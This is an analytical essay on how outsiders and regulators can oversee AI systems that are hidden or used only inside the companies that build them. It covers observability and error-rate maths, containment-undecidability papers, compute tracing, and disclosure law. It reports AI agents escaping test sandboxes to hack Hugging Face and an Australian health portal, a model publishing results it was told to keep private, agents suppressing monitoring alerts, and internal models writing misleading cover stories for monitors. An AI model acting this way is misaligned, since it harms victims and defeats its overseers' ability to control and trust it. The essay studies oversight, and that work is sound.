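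Suppose the city publishes a monthly figure, x₁, for how many more tenants than usual are in rent arrears. The welfare office keeps secret a second figure, x₂, the number of wrongful suspensions above the legal limit. Each month x₁ falls to 90 per cent of its previous value and x₂ to 50 per cent. Neither affects the other, perhaps because a charity pays the rent of everyone the office wrongly suspends. In matrix notation, the state (x₁, x₂) is multiplied each month by A = diag(0.9, 0.5), and the published reading is C times the state, with C = [1 0].

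A two-variable system is observable if its "observability matrix", formed by stacking C on top of CA, has rank 2, meaning two independent rows. Here the rows are [1 0] and [0.9 0]. The second is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1 and the two variables cannot both be recovered. The published figures run x₁, 0.9x₁, 0.81x₁ and so on, and never include x₂, so an office with 40 excess suspensions and one with 4,000 produce identical figures, however long anyone collects them.

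Now suppose the charity closes and every ten excess suspensions put one more tenant into arrears the following month. The second variable then feeds the first with weight 0.1:

A = [0.9 0.1; 0 0.5], so CA = [0.9 0.1].

The rows [1 0] and [0.9 0.1] are independent, so the rank is 2 and an outsider can now recover the secret number from two published ones. If arrears are 100 in the first month and 94 in the second, she knows that 90 would have remained anyway. The other 4 came from suspensions, and each suspension adds 0.1, so there were 40 suspensions.

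Small errors can change the result a lot, though. If the city miscounts the second month's arrears by 2, the estimate moves from 40 to 20 or 60. With a weight of 0.001, the rank would still be 2, but the same miscount would shift the estimate by 2,000. The outsider also has to know the matrix. Manheim and Homewood, citing early work in control theory, point out that control relies on a known system as well as on enough feedback. If the outsider believes the weight is 0.1 and it is really 0.05, there were 80 excess suspensions, not 40.

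Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, draw a stronger conclusion from control theory, that nobody can control a system's internal state without observability. This goes too far in the linear theory. Controllability and observability are mathematical duals, meaning that transposing the matrices turns the test for one into the test for the other, but a system can have either without the other. In the version where suspensions don't affect arrears, suppose the overseer can make an adjustment each month that changes both numbers by the same amount. The controllability matrix has columns (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), so its rank is 2, and she could bring both numbers to zero within two months if she knew where they started. Without x₂, she can't know how large the adjustments should be.

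### How often an overseer must be wrong

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes exact readings. When evidence is noisy, it is more useful to ask what the lowest error rate is that an overseer can achieve.

Let P be the probability distribution of what she sees if the system complies, and Q the distribution if it is in breach. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A standard result in the theory of hypothesis testing is that, for any test whatever:

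false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

To prove this, suppose she raises an alarm whenever what she sees falls in some set S. Her false-alarm rate is P(S) and her miss rate is 1 − Q(S), so they add up to 1 − (Q(S) − P(S)). By definition, Q(S) − P(S) cannot exceed the distance, so the sum is at least 1 minus the distance. The best choice of S reaches this bound, and adding randomness to the test cannot take her below it.

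If the distance is 0, the two error rates add up to at least 1. An overseer who tolerates false alarms in 5 per cent of compliant cases will miss at least 95 per cent of breaches. She could do just as well by ignoring the evidence, rolling a twenty-sided die and raising an alarm on a 1.

If the distance is 0.1, the error rates add up to at least 0.9. With the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms, she misses at least 85 per cent of breaches. Suppose she looks once at each of 1,000 welfare offices, of which 100 are breaking the law. She catches at most 15 of them and wrongly accuses 45 of the other 900, so at least three-quarters of her accusations are false, which makes them a poor basis for fines.

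Even at a distance of 0.1, both error rates fall towards zero if she can observe the same offices repeatedly and the observations are independent, although this may take a great many observations. They never fall when the distance is 0. The premise that a hidden system gives no evidence is therefore true only when the distance is exactly 0, which is a strong condition for a system that affects people.

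The operator has some influence over the distance. Publishing annual totals instead of monthly figures can shrink the distance but cannot increase it, because a summary contains no information that was missing from the original. An office that intends to break the law can also choose breaches that resemble compliance, such as suspending people who rarely appeal. Outsiders may therefore learn a good deal from a model that breaks the law by accident and very little from one designed to break it.

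### Whether undetectable effects matter

If a welfare office keeps its AI system's scores secret, outsiders can still see when payments stop. Most hidden systems that matter to the public have visible effects like this, so outsiders usually have some evidence about them.

A defender of secrecy can argue that hiding a system does the public no harm. If the system has effects that outsiders can detect, they can oversee it through those effects. If it has none, it harms nobody and needs no oversight.

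The first half is too hasty, since an effect can be detectable and still leave a distance of 0.1. The second half treats an effect that nobody can detect as if it did not exist. If the monthly factor for excess suspensions in the charity version of the example is 1.5 instead of 0.5, they grow by half each month. Forty become about 2,300 in ten months while the published arrears fall steadily. Throughout those months, an outsider would correctly say that she could detect no effects. If the charity then runs out of money, the whole problem appears at once.

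People may also notice a harm but be unable to trace it to the system, as when a claimant can't tell whether a score or a caseworker stopped her payment. If caseworkers would have made the same mistakes in the same numbers, outsiders could see no difference between a compliant model and an unlawful one, even when thousands of people know they were harmed.

Some evidence arrives too late to correct the breach it reveals. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as a state from which there is no return to the states one wants. A tenant evicted in January does not get her flat back when she is repaid in the spring. Even when suspensions do affect arrears, they first show up in the second month's figure, so even the best possible outsider is at least a month late. This delay is tolerable for most breaches, but it means that oversight cannot correct an irreversible one, though the evidence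 may help prevent the next.

A system may also break a rule without any further effect. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) describes two programs that give the same output for every input, except that one first writes a secret into its memory and erases it. Nobody could tell them apart from their outputs, yet anyone with access to the memory could have copied the secret before it was erased. Many legal rules likewise apply to the processing itself. An intelligence service that unlawfully reads a citizen's letters has wronged her even if it finds nothing of interest and never acts on what it read.

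The dilemma holds only for a system that never has any effects and is subject to no rules about what happens inside it. Few systems anyone would want to build are like that.

### An agent that nobody can read

Suppose a company starts an AI agent inside an encrypted computation and destroys the only key. The company can see that the machine is running and can cut the power, but neither it nor anyone else can read the agent's inputs, internal operation or outputs.

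If the agent has no connection to the outside world, the defender of secrecy is right that there is nothing to oversee beyond its electricity use, though someone who thought the agent itself could suffer would disagree. But there is also little reason to run it. Fox, following the philosopher David Chalmers, points out that a completely contained machine cannot help with any real-world problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about an AI locked in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. People would be safe from the AI but would get nothing out of it.

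If the agent has a bank account and trades through intermediaries, so that nobody can link a trade to it, even the company becomes an outsider. Under ordinary secrecy, somebody knows what happened and could be made to disclose it. Here, a court can order the company to hand over its records, but it has none, and its employees have nothing to leak.

The company can cut the agent's power, but this correction is indiscriminate because the company would do the same to an honest trader and a fraudulent one. It can also measure how much electricity the machine uses. If fraud took more computation than honest trading, the readings would differ and the company would have some evidence, unless the agent kept its consumption constant. If consumption is constant and the trades are untraceable, all four premises are true of the company as well as the public, and the argument holds for both. People can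 still oversee the decision to start such an agent and destroy the key, because human beings made that decision and a legislature could forbid it or require that conditions be met first.

A middle course is to let the agent answer questions with only yes or no. Alfonseca and colleagues attribute this proposal to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who meant it to protect people from manipulation by a very capable AI. By Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, though, each answer can add at most one bit to the overseer's control. Restricting the agent's answers limits both the damage it can do and what anyone can learn about it, so an overseer who relies on this method is counting on the restriction to make up for what they cannot observe.

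### Claims that full access would not be enough

Other arguments conclude that people cannot monitor or contain advanced AI even if they can see all of it. These are easily confused with arguments about hidden systems because both claim that something is impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy separate the two by classifying impossibility results by mechanism. In their classification, unobservability belongs with the problems of indistinguishability, in which different states produce the same data and collecting more of it does not help. Undecidability belongs with the problems of deduction, in which all the information may be available but no finite procedure reaches the right answer in every case.

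Alfonseca, Rahwan and colleagues rely on undecidability. They imagine a checker that receives an AI system's complete program and all its input, including the state of the world. The checker must decide in finite time whether running the program will harm people. They even assume a precise definition of harm.

They then show that no such checker can always be right. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that T itself does no harm, and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect harm checker could determine whether any program halts on any input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. To apply the result to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds, they assume that such a machine could run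 any program that a general-purpose computer can run.

In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Rahwan explains that people waiting for a containment algorithm to finish would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it.

Nothing is hidden from this checker, so the theorem is not evidence about secrecy, and more access would not help the checker. An overseer who faces a total variation distance of zero could not do better by being more intelligent.

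The theorem is also weaker than the paper's title implies. It rules out any single procedure that can check the safety of every program, but leaves open whether people can show that a particular program is safe. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers have also verified that a particular operating system meets its specification.

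One of the paper's illustrations supports CSER. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before they halt, and note that the best one known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps. At the time, nobody knew whether about 40 five-state machines would ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that halts runs longer. People solved this case even though the general problem is undecidable, but it took decades, and the programs are tiny compared with any AI model.

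Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a fully general programming language and take the whole world as its input. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER has the stronger argument on computability, since programmers write a great deal of predictable software in fully general languages. The two sides are closer on practical difficulty. CSER concedes that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees and calls this a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods may work, with an error rate that could at best be arbitrarily small but never zero. Regulators accept error rates above zero for aircraft and medicines. Whether they should do so for a machine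 that might cause an irreversible catastrophe depends on the stakes, which the theorem does not address.

Fox objects to the result on different grounds. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's that Alfonseca and colleagues also use, covers only properties that depend on what a program computes from its inputs. Fox thinks containment also depends on how a program computes, as his example of the erased secret shows, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable. But he agrees that containment is undecidable if it means only that the outputs do no harm, which is the definition Alfonseca and colleagues chose. He also suspects that containment in his own sense is undecidable. His evidence includes five role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI and persuaded three of his human gatekeepers to let him out. These experiments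 are good evidence that people can be persuaded, but they have little bearing on decidability.

Yampolskiy makes the broader claim that advanced AI is unmonitorable, as well as unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. He argues that people are too slow to follow it and may not understand what they see, that new abilities cannot be detected before they emerge, and that an AI might cooperate only until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. The argument from human slowness is the easiest to answer, because oversight programs can work at a machine's speed. An overseer who cannot predict a new ability may still notice it soon after it appears. The possibility that an AI is only pretending to cooperate is harder to dismiss. Until it acts, its behaviour may be identical to that of a trustworthy system, and then an overseer could not tell the two apart even if she saw every output. She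 would have to find the difference inside the model, if there is one she can recognise.

The formal proof of uncontrollability is less alarming than the claim. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that it covers explicit control, in which an agent takes commands literally, and that it relies on self-referential paradoxes. The same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's attempts to control herself. Institutions routinely oversee people, though imperfectly, so a proof that applies equally to people cannot show that overseeing AI is pointless. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results like this rule out 100 per cent guarantees.

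Newer papers have not closed this gap. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) offers another proof from undecidability that perfect alignment, meaning complete agreement between an AI's behaviour and human values, is unattainable. It proposes letting AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. To explore this, the researchers had language models debate ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 comments. When other participants provoked them, the open models shifted their opinions more than the proprietary ones did. This gives some evidence of how easily models influence one another in conversation, but it doesn't test the proof. The researchers could also measure the shifts only because they could read every comment.

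Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the undecidability result for arbitrary models and recommend building systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), shows that if a model always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2 to the power L inputs. That is hopeless in practice, so Melo and colleagues suggest a filter, a second program that judges each output before it leaves the system and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

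Someone has to define what the filter should accept. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may never halt, and it may do harm through a series of outputs that each look innocent, so Melo and colleagues would also cap the number of steps. The theorem doesn't rule out the filter, because the filter checks each output after it is produced instead of predicting it. But the filter works only for someone who sees all the outputs. The operator of a hidden system can see them, while outsiders can't even tell whether the operator has switched the filter on.

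## What effects and traces reveal

Outsiders who cannot see an AI system's outputs have to infer what it is doing from its effects on people and the resources it consumes. A victim may come forward, or thousands of decisions may form a pattern even though no single one looks suspicious. If neither happens, outsiders can still look for the electricity, chips and buildings that computation needs, whatever its purpose.

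### Victims who notice, and victims who don't

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. A version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. No outsider could see that model's outputs until they reached another company's servers.

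Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, illustrates how much a competent victim can work out alone. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It reconstructed the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, and reported it to law enforcement. But it did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. The research model was neither, and Hugging Face had no particular reason to suspect a model it had never heard of.

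OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to 11–13 July. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which staff did not yet connect with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the login credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files, and Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

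OpenAI had far better access to these agents than any outsider, yet it took a week to realise what they had done. It had also received earlier alerts. After one on 27 June, responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, but the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* claim that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it.

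In the second incident, on 18 June, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was working on a question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The portal holds aggregate figures, separately from individual claims, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed patient records. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the portal, did not detect the intrusion. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

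Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told Services Australia at 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff found the email the following afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese told the public on 24 September. OpenAI explained the weeks between discovery and notification by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

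| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim learns of the intrusion | Shortly before 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim learns who did it | 20 July | 11 September |
| Public learns of the intrusion | 16 July | 24 September |
| Public learns who did it | 21 July | 24 September |

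News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare activity. The review also found activity involving three other Australian public bodies. One victim noticing a harm therefore led to the discovery of several that others had missed, but only through the operator's records, because nothing in Hugging Face's logs would have led an outsider to a portal in Australia.

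Services Australia, the affected agency, also had to rely heavily on OpenAI's account, which changed. The email of 10 September said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. When OpenAI apologised on 29 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. Services Australia could at least examine its own servers, while the public could only compare the two statements.

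### Patterns across many people

A Dutch parent who lost her childcare benefit in 2014 knew who had harmed her, because the letter came from the tax authority. She was much less likely to know how it had chosen her or how many other parents had received similar letters.

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a minor paperwork error, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a risk classification model that scored applications and sent the riskiest to an official for checking. The model considered, among other factors, whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

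The public learned in stages what had happened to these families. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to parents who used a particular childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of them, could see that these were not isolated mistakes. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament then pursued the story. But there was no full official account of how nationality entered the scoring until July 2020, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority published its investigation and found the practice unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

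Little of the evidence that broke the story concerned the model. A fraud team had singled out the Eindhoven agency, and officials applied the harsh repayment rules whether or not a score had flagged the family. This is a serious problem for overseeing hidden systems through their effects. Parents felt the effects of these decisions, and the Ombudsman agreed that the authority had treated them badly, about three years before the public could examine the role of scoring.

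Could parents have found the pattern themselves by pooling their letters? Suppose a benefits office approves 50 per cent of applications from one group and 45 per cent from another. An outsider wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time if there is no gap, and finds a gap of this size 80 per cent of the time if there is one. The standard approximation for the number of cases she needs in each group is

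n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. The middle term measures how much individual outcomes vary, and the denominator is the square of the gap. She needs about 3,120 cases altogether. If only one applicant in ten reports the result, the office must make about 31,200 decisions before she has enough. Because the formula squares the gap, smaller differences take far more cases to detect. To tell 50 from 49 per cent, she would need about 39,200 cases per group.

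All this assumes that people who report are typical of those who don't. Refused applicants may have more reason to report than approved ones, or they may be too frightened or exhausted to do so. The next table shows how the second group's figures change when reporting depends on the office's decision. The office makes 15,600 decisions about this group, and one in ten approved applicants reports.

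| | Approved | Refused | Reports from approved | Reports from refused | Approval rate among reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office approves 50% of this group | 7,800 | 7,800 | 780 | 953 (12.2%) | 45% |
| Office approves 45% of this group | 7,020 | 8,580 | 702 | 702 (8.2%) | 50% |

In the first row, the office treats both groups alike, but refused applicants in this group report slightly more often than others. If everyone in the comparison group reports at 10 per cent, that group's approval rate appears to be 50 per cent, and the outsider sees a five-point gap that does not exist. In the second row, the office approves fewer people in this group, but refused applicants report slightly less often, so the outsider sees no gap. A shift of about two percentage points in who comes forward can produce either mistake. Collecting more reports of the same kind only makes the outsider more confident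 in the wrong answer.

Some reporting biases do less damage than this. Suppose refused applicants in both groups report three times as often as approved ones. The approval rates among reports fall to 25 and 21.4 per cent, which are badly wrong as estimates, but the odds of approval are still 1.22 times as high in the first group as in the second, the same as among all applicants. An outsider can therefore still use the reports to compare the groups. She can't correct for a reporting difference between the groups if she doesn't know its size, and to measure it she would normally need the office's own totals.

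The remedy is to choose cases without regard to their outcomes. Sweeney did this in her study of search advertisements by listing names first and then recording which ads appeared for each. Outsiders studying a benefits office could survey randomly chosen households about their applications, though this would be expensive. The office could also publish approvals and refusals by group, which would show whether there is a gap without revealing anyone's score.

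Even then, the outsider has learned only about the office as a whole. The groups may have made different kinds of claim, or caseworkers may have treated them differently after the model scored them equally.

### Electricity, chips and buildings

Physical traces can exist even when no one has complained about a system or been affected by it. A large computing site needs land, a grid connection and cooling equipment, so it tends to leave planning records and show up in satellite photographs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews what governments could learn from such evidence and from the hardware itself. Electricity meters already record how much power a site uses, and analysts can use that figure to estimate roughly how many calculations a large cluster of chips performs. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre.

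It is hard to infer the purpose of computing from its amount. A long AI training run draws a lot of power steadily, but climate simulation, molecular modelling and financial modelling also need heavy computing, and Ansari concludes that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish them. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often this method would mistake something else for AI training. Some training runs also use little power by industrial standards. Training BLOOM, a language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than many factories use.

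Chip sales records are similarly limited, because they show only what a buyer could compute with the chips, and only if the buyer kept them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions depend on someone being able to tell where chips end up and what their owners do with them. According to Ansari, the controls themselves provide no way to check either. A buyer may divert chips through a third country, rent equivalent computing power from a cloud company, or combine many weaker chips.

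More detailed readings give better results. Cloud companies record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how heavily the customer uses the network. Classifiers have combined such data with measurements of processor and memory use to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But this works only if the cloud company cooperates, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A company that owns its computers leaves no such records with anyone else, and a model for internal use may well run on such computers.

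If undeclared training runs are rare, most alarms will be false, as they were for the overseer of 1,000 welfare offices. If 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were undeclared training runs, and a classifier correctly labelled 95 per cent of those runs and 95 per cent of the other jobs, about five out of six of its alarms would be false.

Even if a regulator knows for certain that a company is running an AI model at a particular site, she doesn't know whether the model obeys the law. If a lawful computation and an unlawful one draw the same power, the total variation distance between their readings is zero, so she can't tell them apart by metering power. In July, a meter outside the data centre would probably have given much the same readings whether OpenAI's agents were attacking their assigned targets or Hugging Face.

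The size of these traces is also a poor guide to how much a system matters. A model that scores housing benefit claims could run on an ordinary office server, with no visible trace to photograph, yet cause thousands of people to lose the money they need for rent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that AI systems increasingly gain ability from computing at the time of use, for example by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. On this account, a system might reach a given ability with only a hundredth of the training computation it would otherwise need. The size of a training run would then be weaker evidence of what the finished system can do.

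Physical traces are most useful for detecting that an AI system exists, which is hardest to establish from other evidence. An unexplained heat signature or a very large power bill gives a regulator reason to ask what a company is computing, though neither is enough to answer the question.

### Delay, attribution and harms nobody notices

Twelve weeks passed between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's email. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said this had allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but it depends on the operator monitoring its own system and choosing to report what it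 finds. Outsiders who rely on statistics cannot shorten the delay in the same way, because they have to wait for enough decisions to accumulate. If the benefits office decides 10,000 applications a year, the 31,200 decisions in the example take more than three years, and the office may have replaced the model by then.

Attribution can depend on leaks. Nolan (2026) describes an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, based partly on unnamed employees who said they had known for weeks. In the Hugging Face case, the victim already had the name of an OpenAI server in its files and might eventually have identified the source. Services Australia had not begun to look, so if OpenAI had said nothing about the Medicare portal, the agency would have had to discover the intrusion and then connect it to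 a model that nobody outside the company could examine.

Outsiders can sometimes see an effect of an AI system without recognizing its significance. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI apparently disclosed this at least ten weeks later. Until then, anyone who saw the post would have had little reason to suspect that a model had escaped its restrictions.

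The incidents on record are therefore a selective sample. They include harms that a victim detected, an operator disclosed or an employee leaked, and outsiders can't tell what share of all incidents these are. Anthropic, a rival AI company, told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That is reassuring if the search was good, but outsiders can't check that. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. Any victims it finds may learn of the breaches the way Services Australia did.

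## Duties to report on systems that are never released

Services Australia learned who had entered its Medicare portal because OpenAI decided to tell it. Legislatures can require companies to disclose such incidents, and several have begun to do so. But most of these requirements take effect when a company releases a model, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

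*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. An unreleased model may be finished and in heavy daily use within that organisation.

### What release exposes

When a company releases a model, outsiders start testing it. Users post its mistakes, researchers run it on their own benchmarks, and a person it harms knows which product to complain about. The company can't easily stop any of this. Legislators have also made formal duties start at release, partly because a release is public.

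When a model stays inside the company, its only users are employees, who are under the company's authority. Outsiders have to rely on traces the model leaves or on what the company tells them. Every well-known model goes through this stage, and a model could stay in it permanently. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models all spend months in internal use and testing before the public gets them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition, and it planned to hold that model back for months.

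Developers delay release partly for safety testing, which is a good reason, and partly for commercial reasons. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers may be worth more to its developer as a private tool than as a product, since selling it would speed up competitors too. Google, for example, gives its engineers an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data.

The gap between internal and public models had apparently grown by late 2026. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones, and that the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release. The sources also say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their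 reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility includes its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

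None of the sources is named, so readers cannot tell who had used the models and who had only heard about them. Mills cites public evidence that strong unreleased models exist, including mathematical results from both companies, but there is much less public evidence that the models are uncontrollable. Anthropic's reply identifies the main weakness of internal-only use as a safety measure. Restricting a dangerous model to internal use would keep it away from criminals and careless customers, but the company would go on using it with fewer people watching.

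### The dangers of a model at work inside

Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They argue that a model may be riskier inside a company than outside because it may lack the safeguards of the released version and have wider permissions, and because the company is likely to use it for its most valuable work, above all developing more AI.

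Their first scenario is a loss of control. A company unknowingly uses a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to automate AI research. The work requires access to computing power and training pipelines, which the system can use to influence later models. If the company has also replaced some of its safety researchers with the system, fewer people are left to notice.

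The second scenario can happen even if the AI obeys its owner. A company whose AI speeds up AI research gains a lead, which it can use to speed up its research further. If this happens in private, the company could accumulate enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before any government realised what was going on.

AI Frontiers adds the risks of theft and sabotage. A foreign government that steals a released model is still months behind the leaders, so the internal model is the better target. A saboteur might corrupt a model during development, and if that model helps to train its successors, they could inherit the flaw. Competition is unlikely to solve these problems, because the strongest security is expensive, slows research and partly benefits rivals who haven't paid for it.

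In 2025 these were mostly projections. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence on whether companies used internal models with minimal scrutiny. Some evidence has since emerged. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, and according to the lawsuit described below, the company reported in October 2026 that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These incidents support the claim that internal controls can fail, but they are not evidence that any model had a long-term plan, and the scenario about political power remains speculative.

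The remedy Stix and colleagues propose is a set of overlapping measures:

- Companies extend their safety policies to internal use, and test for scheming before staff start using a model.
- Written rules determine which people may use which internal systems, and for what.
- A dedicated team supervises internal deployment, under a separate oversight board.
- The company shares a model's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before internal deployment.
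- Companies and governments prepare joint emergency plans.

Most of these measures would improve the operator's oversight of its own system. Government agencies would learn something from the shared documents, but the public would see nothing directly. Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies and suggest that governments offer them access to energy and better security in return for transparency. They draw on the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where risk assessment starts well before anything is on sale. The comparison is persuasive about when to assess risk but less helpful about what to assess, because a regulator can list dangerous pathogens by name and nobody has an equally settled list of dangerous model capabilities.

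### Objections to disclosure

A report that describes an internal model's abilities and the gaps in its safeguards would be useful to a thief, and each person who receives it might leak it. This is a strong argument against publishing the details, but a weaker one against reporting them confidentially to a government agency. It is a very weak argument against disclosing that a model exists and what the company uses it for, since a capable foreign intelligence service presumably already assumes both.

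Companies also object that reports give away trade secrets. Sokhansanj describes a federal lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and posted their summaries.

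Confidential reporting avoids much of this objection, but legislators who promise secrecy to get a reporting law passed may find it expensive to make the reports public later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The government may owe compensation if it publishes data it had promised to keep confidential, but a company that files data knowing the government may publish them has no such claim.

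The burden of reporting is the weakest objection for companies of this size. AI Frontiers expects that disclosure "need not be a significant imposition", and a company can summarize a risk assessment it has already done with little work. The burden would be more serious for small developers, but California exempts them from most of its rules.

### What California requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the first American law with a duty aimed specifically at internal use. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that "deploy" could usually cover more than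 public or commercial release. California ruled out that reading five months later by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

The choice of definition decides which documents exist for a model that nobody outside the company ever uses.

| Document | When the company owes it | Who receives it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, describing how the company manages catastrophic risk | At all times, with a yearly review | Everyone | The text, with permitted redactions |
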